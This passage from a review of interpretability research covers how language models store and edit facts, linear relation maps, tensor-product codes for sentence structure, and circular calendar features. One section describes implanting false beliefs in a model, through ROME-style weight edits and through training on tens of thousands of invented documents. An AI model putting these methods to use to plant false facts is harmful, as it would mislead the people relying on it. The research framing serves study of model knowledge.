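where $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each neuron has a key $k_i$, the weights it uses to read the stream, and a value $v_i$, the vector it adds. A neuron whose key matches the vector for France could have a value that raises the score of "Paris". (Attention also has "keys" and "values", but they are unrelated.)

One study examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. Annotators read the 25 training passages that most activated each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, and they found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as passages that end in "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows.

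The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's most favoured word matched the actual next word in its key's top passage in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. Most values still had no such simple interpretation.

A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any individual value. The model therefore usually combines hundreds of entries rather than retrieving one that contains the answer. Researchers still use the key-value interpretation, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that these memories are almost as easy to interpret as a separately trained dictionary.

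### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the initial vectors of "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. The third run repeats the corrupted one but restores the activation at one token and one layer to its clean value. The effect of that activation is

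$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as they process its last token.

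They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called ROME. It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP as a memory. The key $k$ is now the whole pattern of neuron activations that a subject produces, not the weights of one neuron. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for an output vector $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes $W$ so that $k$ produces $v$. If different subjects had perpendicular keys, the new matrix would be

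$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k$ gives $v$, and any key perpendicular to $k$ gives the same output as before. Real keys overlap, and the full method corrects for that overlap. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

A successful ROME edit does not show that the fact was stored in the MLP that ROME changed. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew and editing each one at several layers. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best where tracing locates the fact. But at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and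 adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One possible explanation is that layers add to the residual stream, so an edit can work by adding enough of "Paris" to outweigh "Seattle" without removing it. This may be possible in many places. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that editing leaves the original facts in the model. A sparse mask fitted to a small set of edits also recovered the original answers for edited facts outside that set.

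Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. They used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then trained the best edit they could for those heads. This made the model about as truthful as training with no restriction on location. But the best edits for 16 random heads often worked just as well. Editing a single random head also worked as well for 5 of the 24 heads they tried. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a particular place in the model can control an answer, but it does not show that the model stores the knowledge there.

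### Do edited facts have consequences?

If the capital of France moved to Lyon, the answers to many other questions would change too. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether a model's answers change accordingly. *SUIT* (2025) compares three methods that, like ROME, rewrite MLP weights directly. The scores below are for 100 single edits, where 1 is perfect, and the example questions are for an imagined edit to Lyon:

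| What the question requires | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | What is the capital of the French Republic? | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A further fact about the new answer | Which rivers meet in the capital of France? | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| A logical by-product of the relation | Lyon is the capital of which country? | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| A subject reached through another fact | What is the capital of the country that Bordeaux is in? | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

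Even these scores may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) notes that 31.9% of the benchmark's test questions about consequences have answers that appear word for word in the edit, so a model can get those questions right by repeating the answer.

The zeros make sense if facts are attached to the words that retrieve them. ROME-like edits link the new answer to the activations that "France" produces in particular layers. The question about Bordeaux doesn't contain "France", and the model may only work out the country in layers after the edited ones.

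Other tests had similar results. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that models edited with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit often answer the original question correctly but struggle to use the new fact in reasoning. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026), models fine-tuned on the changed facts also scored very low on related ones. Newer methods do somewhat better. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) presents a method that beat the strongest earlier one by 9.4% on questions that combine two to four facts, though the methods were given every changed fact needed to answer them.

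Training on varied text seems to work much better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. AlphaEdit mostly failed on indirect questions, such as estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Training on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, often succeeded. The model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Models trained this way also mostly kept to their false facts in debates with another model.

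The comparison somewhat favours the documents. A language model wrote them from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true. That description included some of the fact's implications, so the trained model may have learned some consequences from the documents instead of deriving them. AlphaEdit received the same description as a list of single-sentence claims. Still, some effects were far-reaching. For example, a false law of gravity changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

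Facts that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile. The model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The model evidently retained both the true law and the false one, and the type of question determined which it used.

Edits can also damage knowledge they were not meant to change. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad, without costing it accuracy* (2026) examines how models choose between their own knowledge and a document they are given, testing them on unedited facts. In the clearest case, 1,000 edits left the model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, unchanged. But its error in judging when to trust a document was about twenty times that of a model with comparable random weight changes.

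### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one simple operation could take the model from any subject to the right object, for instance from any country to its capital. They approximated this part of the computation as

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the activation at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and $o$ is the final activation, which the model converts into its answer. The matrix $W$ describes how small changes in $s$ affect $o$, averaged over eight examples. The vector $b$ is the same for every subject, and the number $\beta$ corrects $W$, which underestimates the size of the changes.

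Suppose the vector for France is (2, 1, 0, 3), where the first two numbers encode the capital and the last two encode the language. A matrix that keeps the first two numbers gives (2, 1), which the output stage could convert to "Paris". A matrix that keeps the last two gives (0, 3), which it could convert to "French". Such a matrix works only if the subject's vector already contains the attribute in a form that weighted sums can extract.

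Hernandez and colleagues tested linear maps for 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts the model recalled correctly. For almost half of the relations, the map predicted the same first token as the model for more than 60% of subjects. The researchers also used the maps in reverse to work out how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would name the guitar instead of the trumpet as his instrument. The map for companies and their CEOs failed even though the model recalled the answers correctly, so the model probably retrieves CEOs in a non-linear way.

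Whether a relation looks linear may depend mainly on how prominent the attribute is in the subject's vector. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found that linear maps matched OLMo-3-7B's answer for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The study then used neutral prompts such as "France is known for" to estimate what the model was ready to produce about each subject. Linear maps tended to work better for relations where this estimate ranked the model's answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

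These studies score only the first token of each answer, which makes some maps look better than they are. When Rohweder and colleagues asked the model which universities 91 people had attended, its first token was "University" in 54 cases.

### Is there a table of facts?

A linear map for GPT-J has 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, so 47 of them have about 788 million. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, replaced them all with one small tensor network. It compresses the subject's vector into a short list $s'$ and a vector for the relation into another, $r'$, then combines them using a three-way array of numbers $T$:

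$$o'_k = \sum_{i,j} T_{ijk}\, s'_i\, r'_j$$

Finally, it expands $o'$ into a full-sized vector for the answer. If $s'$ and $o'$ have 100 numbers each and $r'$ has 8, the whole network has only about 932,000 numbers. Tensor networks with fewer than a million numbers answered correctly more often than the separate maps, which were right 41% of the time on average when each was estimated from eight examples.

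To find out why so few numbers are enough, Christ and colleagues applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps produce the gender that the model associates with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic. These maps worked about equally well on each other's subjects, at around 65%. Maps that produce countries also formed a group, whether the subjects were landmarks or languages. The researchers concluded that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country" or "gender", and don't represent separate relations.

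An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues fits this conclusion. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and combined the constant $b$ from the map for capitals with the subject term $\beta Ws$ from the map for largest cities. The combined map produced the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original map for capitals, while the constant alone produced none. The matrix seems to extract something like "important cities of this country", and the constant then makes the capital more likely.

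Shared properties can't be the whole reason for the compression, because most of the original 47 relations have little in common and their maps still compressed well. The tensor networks also had an advantage in the comparison, because Christ and colleagues trained them directly on the right answers. On new subjects in a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps were right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. They worked for new relations only if these closely resembled ones from training. Arithmetic was an exception, with an average accuracy of 96% on new operations such as adding or subtracting a particular number.

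A language model seems to build a profile of the subject in its activations and then extract properties from it with a limited set of general operations. This description seems more accurate than a table of facts, where each pair of subject and relation has its own cell that can be read or rewritten without changing the others. In a model, one neuron contributes to many predictions, one property answers several questions, and rewriting a fact can leave the original in place.

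The MLPs that write the profile could still contain many separate entries for individual subjects. This seems especially likely for facts about CEOs and parents, because almost every subject has a different answer and a coarse property would be little help.

### Places and dates

Some properties in a subject's profile are numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could read where places are and when events happened from the activations of Llama models. Critics objected that this was only a correlation. Chen, Gan and colleagues tested this objection for places in *More than Correlation* (2023) by editing the coordinates inside two smaller models, including GPT-Neo.

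Researchers trained a classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last layer. Changing the city's activation in an earlier layer so that a coordinate probe's reading moved closer to the true location made the classifier more accurate. Moving the reading farther away made it less accurate, and random changes had no effect. Giving Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the scores of Argentina and Brazil and lowered those of Japan and China, but the classifier's top answer didn't change.

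The classifier isn't part of the model, so Chen and colleagues also tested how well the model itself completed sentences like "Paris is located in the country of". Moving the coordinates closer to the truth raised accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, while moving them away reduced it to nearly zero. They suggest the model was already close to its best performance, so better coordinates could hardly help. But the drop may have occurred just because repeatedly pushing an activation away from the truth damages it, and the small improvement is weak evidence that the model relies on a map.

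A model without a map could produce similar results. If it represents only which country or region a city is in, a probe can still estimate coordinates from that, and an edit based on the probe will shift the model's scores for countries. A better test would be to ask the model which of two cities in the same country is further north, then check whether editing only the latitude reverses its answer. Chen and colleagues didn't test dates. The representation of time and other quantities may be curved, in which case a linear probe would capture only part of it.

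### Hierarchies of concepts

Knowledge about places also has levels, since Osaka is in Japan, Japan in Eastern Asia and Eastern Asia in Asia. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, fitted a separate linear map for each step up such hierarchies. They used the maps in reverse to find a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". To test a direction, they checked whether it identified the right parent, and whether swapping one parent's direction for another's made the model rate the new parent as more likely than the old one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rates were:

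| Domain | Right parent identified (%) | Successful edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68 | 67 |
| Research topics | 52 | 35 |
| People | 89 | 65 |
| Organisations | 93 | 57 |
| Organisms | 72 | 57 |

For example, the edits made the model classify the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but failed to make it classify LeBron James as a tennis player. Both measures were highest when the researchers limited the reversed maps to between 150 and 250 dimensions, out of the several thousand in the activations.

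Sakata and colleagues also applied maps from one domain to another. The maps often still identified the right parents, but the edits worked much less well and almost never succeeded for some pairs of domains. The directions that control the model's answers therefore differ from those a probe can share across domains, and seem to be specific to each domain.

The hierarchies may nevertheless have a similar shape in every domain. Sakata and colleagues compared the arrangement of the parent directions using a measure of distance between shapes. Pairs of hierarchies were mostly 0.3 to 2.5 apart, while hierarchies and sets of ordinary nouns were about 4.3 apart. But the parent directions had been passed through the reversed maps, averaged and rescaled to length one, whereas the nouns' activations were unprocessed. Some of the similarity could come from this processing, and applying the same steps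 with randomly assigned parents would show how much.

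## Do the vectors contain symbols?

Each fact about France or Miles Davis concerns one subject. For a sentence about two animals, the network also has to represent which animal does what. Suppose it added up one vector per word, with (2, 1) for "cats" and (0, 3) for "dogs". These two words would contribute (2, 4) in total whether cats chase dogs or dogs chase cats, so both sentences would get the same vector.

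Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. It arises wherever arrangement matters, as in 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. One solution is to use a separate vector for every combination, such as "cats-as-subject", but Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected this kind of role-specific feature in 1988 because nothing relates it to "cats-as-object". Smolensky instead kept one vector for "cats" and combined it with a vector for the role.

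### Multiplying roles by fillers

In a tensor product representation, each role $i$ has a vector $r_i$, and whatever fills the role has a vector $f_i$. The tensor product $r_i \otimes f_i$ multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second, which gives a grid of numbers. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these grids:

$$T = \sum_i r_i \otimes f_i$$

Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1), and leave out the verb. "Cats chase dogs" is then

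$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cats as subject}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&-3\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dogs as object}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

and "dogs chase cats" is

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&3\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dogs as subject}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cats as object}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

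The top row is the plain sum from before, and the bottom row differs between the sentences. Recovering the subject requires weights that give 1 when applied to the subject role and 0 when applied to the object role. The weights (½, ½) do this, so the subject is half the sum of the two rows. This is (2, 1), or "cats", for the first sentence and (0, 3), or "dogs", for the second. The object is half the difference between the rows.

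The earlier two-unit code for who loves whom has the same form, with the same role vectors and a single number for each person.

### Replacing a network's encoding with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn such a code by themselves. (Smolensky is one of the authors.)

They began with small networks that reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The first half of such a network, the encoder, converts the list into a vector $E$, and the second half, the decoder, produces the output from $E$. The researchers assigned every letter a role and trained a formula to imitate the encoder:

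$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i r_i \otimes f_i\Big) + b$$

Training sets the role vectors, the filler vectors, the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$. The matrix turns the grid into a list of the right length and allows for a code that the network has rotated or stretched. The researchers then discarded the encoder, gave the formula's vector to the network's own decoder, and measured the approximation accuracy, which is the share of outputs that were entirely correct.

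The formula needs to know what the roles are, and the researchers tried five schemes. In the list Q M Z C, the letter M has the following roles:

| Role scheme | Role of M |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second |
| Right-to-left | third from the end |
| Bidirectional | second from the start and third from the end |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z |
| Bag of words | present somewhere |

They applied all five to four types of network, including recurrent networks and transformers. Each type learned to copy lists of up to six letters, reverse them, or interleave letters from the two ends. The bidirectional formula's average accuracy was above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task. The lowest average was 0.973, for a transformer that had to reverse a list from a single vector.

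A formula like this can easily fail. With left-to-right roles, for instance, each letter contributes a fixed amount for its position, so the vectors have to satisfy

$$E(\text{Q M Z}) - E(\text{Q S}) + E(\text{V S}) = E(\text{V M Z})$$

A network need not satisfy this, and left-to-right roles were a poor fit for the recurrent networks that reverse lists. Having more adjustable numbers doesn't explain the success either, because the neighbour scheme, with 729 roles, did worse in every setting than the bidirectional scheme, with only 21. The bag-of-words scheme failed in all 12 of those settings, as it should when order matters. It did reasonably well for networks that sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

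### Seven language models

A language model doesn't have to hold a whole sentence in a single vector. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the activation at the full stop might still hold the whole sentence, because it is the first position that has access to every word. They tested seven models, including Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b.

First, they trained separate decoders to reconstruct the text from the activation at the full stop. The decoders were always right for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". They usually reproduced more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns perfectly, and more than half of sentences with varied grammar. The next step was to give the decoders the formula's vectors instead of the activations. Roles for subject, verb and object gave perfect results on the simple sentences. Bidirectional roles worked well for the lists and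 the varied sentences, and clearly beat roles based on grammar, even with decoders trained to output the sentence's grammatical structure.

The decoders often did better with the formula's vectors than with the real activations they were trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy on the varied sentences rose from 0.71 to 0.96. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model has an imprecise version of the code and that the formula provides a precise one. That seems right for the words and their order. But the formula also removes everything else the activation holds, and they cite evidence that punctuation marks carry information about sentiment and truth. Because the decoders only have to output the words, their accuracy doesn't show whether the discarded part is noise or knowledge in another form.

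A further experiment used GPT-OSS's own answers instead of the separate decoders. The model did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs and transformed sentences in three ways, for example from active to passive voice. The researchers replaced its activations at every token in the variable part of the prompt, in all 25 layers, and the model generated its answers from the replacements.

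In the best formula, each token's activation encodes that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", the activation at "poet" would include "spy" in the role "subject noun, as represented at the object noun". With this formula, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. Formulas in which each activation encodes only its own token did worse.

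These results probably concern how the model stores a question more than how it works out the answer. The formula adds a separate contribution for each token, so it can't represent the product of 3 and −4 as a quantity of its own. If the model still multiplies correctly, it presumably does so while producing its answer, in activations that the researchers did not change.

### Moving "clever" from one noun to another

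If the activations are sums of role-filler pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the rest. Take the sentence "The clever doctor helped the lawyer". To give "clever" to the lawyer, the researchers subtract the formula's vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add its vector for "clever" as the object's adjective:

$$E' = E - W(r_{\text{subject adj.}} \otimes f_{\text{clever}}) + W(r_{\text{object adj.}} \otimes f_{\text{clever}})$$

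The model should then respond as if the sentence had been "The doctor helped the clever lawyer".

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the edits worked in 90.3% of cases on average. When they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, the model usually answered −34 instead of −14. When the model had to put a sentence into the present tense, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked in 98.0% of cases, and moving a phrase such as "near the lawyer" worked in 89.2%.

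To move a word to another role, the researchers edited every token that should carry information about it. When they edited only the word's own activations, replacing one word with another worked almost as well, but moving a word worked much less often. The model therefore seems to store a word's identity fairly locally and to spread information about structure over many tokens.

One might suspect that such edits only change a word's position in the sequence. The researchers tested this with pairs of sentences like these:

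- The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, giving "popular" to the librarian moves the word from fifth to eighth place. But the librarian is the object of the first sentence and part of a phrase about the tutor in the second. If only position mattered, the edit vector for one sentence would also work on the other. The matching vector worked in 94% to 100% of cases. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the mismatched vector worked in at most 7% of cases. In the other four, all with clauses such as "who the professor stops", it worked in 38% to 61% of cases, so linear position seems to play some part.

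### Words in roles the formula has never seen

The edits could have succeeded even if "clever-as-subject-adjective" and "clever-as-object-adjective" had separate vectors, because the formula could have learned each pair of word and role individually. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained the formula on sentences that left out certain pairs, such as "scientist" as subject, and tested it on sentences that contained them. If a word's vectors in different roles were unrelated, the formula could at best work out which words were left over and guess their roles. With $n$ missing pairs, it would guess all the roles correctly with probability $1/n!$, or one in six for three pairs.

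The formula did much better than this for nearly all the small networks, for all seven language models beyond their first layer, and for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. This is the paper's most important result because it directly tests whether a word keeps its identity in a new role.

Whether the formula worked on unseen pairs of roles and fillers depended on how it was trained. If the role and filler vectors have enough dimensions, the formula can fit the training sentences by giving every pair its own arbitrary vector. In a preliminary test on Gemma, Llama and OLMo, a formula trained in the usual way got none of the sentences with unseen pairs right. Adding a penalty for using more dimensions than it needs raised accuracy on these sentences to between 86% and 90%. The penalty can't create a regularity that the activations lack. When the researchers applied the method to artificial models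 they had built without systematic binding, it failed on unseen pairs.

Arithmetic was the exception in GPT-OSS. In a preliminary test with two unseen pairs, accuracy was 43% even with the penalty, below the 50% expected from guessing. A handful of digits may provide too few examples to learn the formula from, or the model may represent numbers in a way that depends more on their position.

### Squares as roles in Othello-GPT

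An Othello board is a natural case for tensor products, with the 64 squares as roles and "mine", "yours" and "empty" as fillers. (The researchers call these colours for short.) An ordinary linear probe has a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations, and nothing in its design connects "mine on f5" with "mine on g5". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* describes a probe for Othello-GPT in which all squares share the same three colour vectors. It turns the activation $x$ into a grid $B$ using a learned linear map, then scores colour $c$ on square $s$ as

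$$r_s^\top B\, f_c$$

This factored probe used 52 numbers per square and two per colour, and was right for 99% of squares, as accurate as the linear probe. The researchers edited the board by adding $r_s (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^\top$ to the grid and translating the change back into the activation. The predicted moves then matched the edited board almost perfectly, even when the researchers edited several squares at once.

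The edits show that the factored directions affect the network's moves, but ordinary linear directions worked just as well in the same test. The researchers tried ten edit strengths for each square in each test position, which made it easier for both methods to succeed.

They also point out that the factored probe has only 57.5% as many parameters as the linear one. This comparison is too generous. A probe with three possible answers depends only on the differences between its three scores, so one can subtract the "empty" direction from all three without changing any probability. That leaves two directions per square, each with 512 numbers:

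| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear, three directions per square | 98,304 |
| Linear, without the redundant direction | 65,536 |
| Factored into squares and colours | 56,582 |
| Factored into rows, columns and colours | 65,670 |

The real saving is about 14%, and the version with rows and columns saves nothing. According to the paper's appendix, that version has enough dimensions to give every square its own pair of directions, so it is essentially the linear probe in another form.

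The researchers tested whether a compressed linear probe could match the factored one. When they used a standard method to shrink the trained linear probe to the factored probe's size, its accuracy fell to 85%. It needed about 50% more parameters than the factored probe to reach 99%. But the researchers trained the factored probe at its final size, so a linear probe trained from the start with fewer dimensions might have done better than one compressed after training.

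Among the learned square vectors, about 60% of each square's nearest neighbours are squares that touch it on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. This fell to 24% when the researchers trained the probe on real boards encoded with random vectors, and to 3% when they trained it on boards with random colours. Othello-GPT's activations therefore seem to contain some of the board's geometry, beyond what the probe's design and typical positions would produce.

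The researchers don't claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate parts for squares and colours. One could use the test with unseen pairs to find out whether the model has a shared code for "mine". One would train the factored probe on positions in which f5 is never "mine", then check whether the probe can recognise and edit that state.

### What a good fit leaves open

In both studies, the researchers had to specify the roles in advance. McCoy and colleagues reply that they were studying how networks represent structure, which is easier in tasks where the relevant structure is obvious. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had the method find the roles automatically. Their strongest defence is that many plausible role schemes failed. But they count a network as a success if any scheme fits, and trying more schemes makes a fit more likely.

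The successful scheme may also make distinctions that the network doesn't. If a network records only positions from the left, bidirectional roles will still fit it perfectly, because the formula can ignore positions from the right. To find out which distinctions the network makes, one would have to simplify the formula until it stopped working. McCoy and colleagues deliberately left this for later work.

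Even with the right roles, the formula can fit several codes. A network could mark order only by scaling each word's vector, as some small recurrent networks do, with the subject at full strength and the object at half. "Cats chase dogs" would be (2, 1) + ½(0, 3) = (2, 2.5), and "dogs chase cats" would be (1, 3.5). This is a tensor product representation whose role vectors have only one number, so the formula would fit it and edits based on the formula would work. But no weighted sum of the total's numbers recovers the subject for every pair of animals. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that each role has its own readable place in the activations.

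The formula also doesn't describe how the network produces its code. Transformers don't normally contain an operation that computes tensor products. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow.

Finally, the researchers tested only tasks that a short symbolic program could do perfectly. These tasks require keeping track of discrete parts, so they are where we would most expect to find symbols. The results don't show how a model represents irony, or a character's growing distrust of a friend. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary language also requires fuzzy statistical judgements, and leave the representations behind those judgements to future work.

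### Systematic parts without systematic behaviour

Critics who still find no human-like systematicity in networks mostly look at behaviour. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer to learn miniature languages from a few examples, and reported that it generalised as systematically as people do. Woydt and colleagues re-examined it and found that 179 of the 200 validation languages combined rules in ways that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which made-up word stands for what. In the hardest language, only 41% of the network's answers were right. It often treated a word meaning "twice" as if it meant "three times", although the examples used a different word for "three times".

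This is good evidence against the claim about that network. It has less bearing on the results from large language models, because Lake and Baroni's network is small and specialised, and Woydt and colleagues tested its answers without examining its activations.

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that researchers often confuse whether a network behaves systematically with whether its representations are systematic. A network can behave systematically on a test by using shortcuts, and it can also have systematic representations but fail to use them. They cite a transformer that learned tasks built by recombining a few hidden variables. A probe could read the variables from its activations, but the network failed on new combinations. It succeeded only after researchers added a component that received those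 variables as an explicit input.

The test with unseen pairs doesn't settle this for language models. McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the formula, and the models' training data probably included most of the words in both roles. They note that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often make mistakes when it is an object. They suggest that networks may learn an orderly code for familiar combinations but no way to extend it to new ones. In a table of word vectors, for example, the vector for "queen" might fit neatly with those for "king", "man" and "woman", but if "queen" had never appeared in training, the table would have no sensible entry for it.

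One could test this explanation by withholding the same pairs from the network and the formula. Suppose "hedgehog" never appeared as an object in the network's training data, and the formula predicts the activation it should produce. If the real activation is far from the prediction, the network has failed to build the representation. If the activation is close but the answer is still wrong, later layers have failed to use the representation.

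Researchers also disagree about what success would mean. Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbols may describe the problem a network solves without describing its mechanism. A network trained on grammar, code and mathematics has to approximate symbolic systems whatever it does inside. The edits are evidence that symbols also describe the mechanism, at least in these tasks, because altering a single part changed GPT-OSS's answers.

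McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's view that networks only approximate a symbol system, rather than simply implementing one as Fodor and Pylyshyn's position would suggest. They point out that about 10% of the edits to GPT-OSS failed. But an edit can fail even in a network with a perfect symbolic code, if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or the formula is inaccurate. The decoders that worked better with the formula's vectors are stronger evidence for an approximate code, at least for word order.

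## What do representations that are not symbol-like look like?

The tasks McCoy and colleagues chose all involve discrete items such as words and digits. Quantities that vary smoothly, such as the time of year or the length of a line of text, are a better place to look for a non-symbolic code. Most of the well-documented examples of such codes have continuous values, but they don't have entangled parts or parts that lose their identity in new roles.

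### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one direction. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations by adding up fixed directions, so it tends to learn many similar directions to cover a circle. The researchers grouped similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

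Engels and colleagues count a feature as reducible if some rotation splits it into two features that are either statistically independent or never active together. Two directions can describe the plane a circle lies in, but the circle meets neither condition, because one coordinate narrows the other to two possible values and both are usually non-zero. On a score that combines the two criteria, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups.

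A circle is a convenient code for calendar arithmetic because adding days becomes rotation. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day $d$ at the angle $\theta = 360° \times d/7$. Moving forward by $n$ days is then a turn of $\varphi = 360° \times n/7$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos(\theta+\varphi)\\ \sin(\theta+\varphi)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta\\ \sin\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

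Friday is day 4, at 205.7°, or the point (−0.90, −0.43). Adding three days means rotating by 154.3°, which has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43. The new first coordinate is 0.81 + 0.19 = 1, and the second is −0.39 + 0.39 = 0. The result, (1, 0), is Monday, reached without an extra step to start a new week.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for the day to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about as many as it would by guessing.

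These edits show that the answer depends on the circle, but not that the model rotates it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that to find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers patched activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching in the other direction made it output the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never output a month.

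The addition itself also uses circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. On the circle with period 5, for example, 6 is at position 1, 8 at position 3 and 14 at position 4. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on ordinary addition and used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, although they had to enlarge the circles tenfold. They also traced the addition in all these tasks to the same 28 neurons.

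A circle can therefore be a reusable part, much like a symbol, but it also has in-between values. In Mistral 7B, the activation for "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday. But when Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points all over the plane, they recorded only which day the model ranked highest, so we don't know whether the model's behaviour also changes gradually. They call the circles linear because each lies in a small linear subspace, though that subspace has more than one dimension. The circles seem better described as multidimensional than as non-symbolic.

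### Counting characters along a curve

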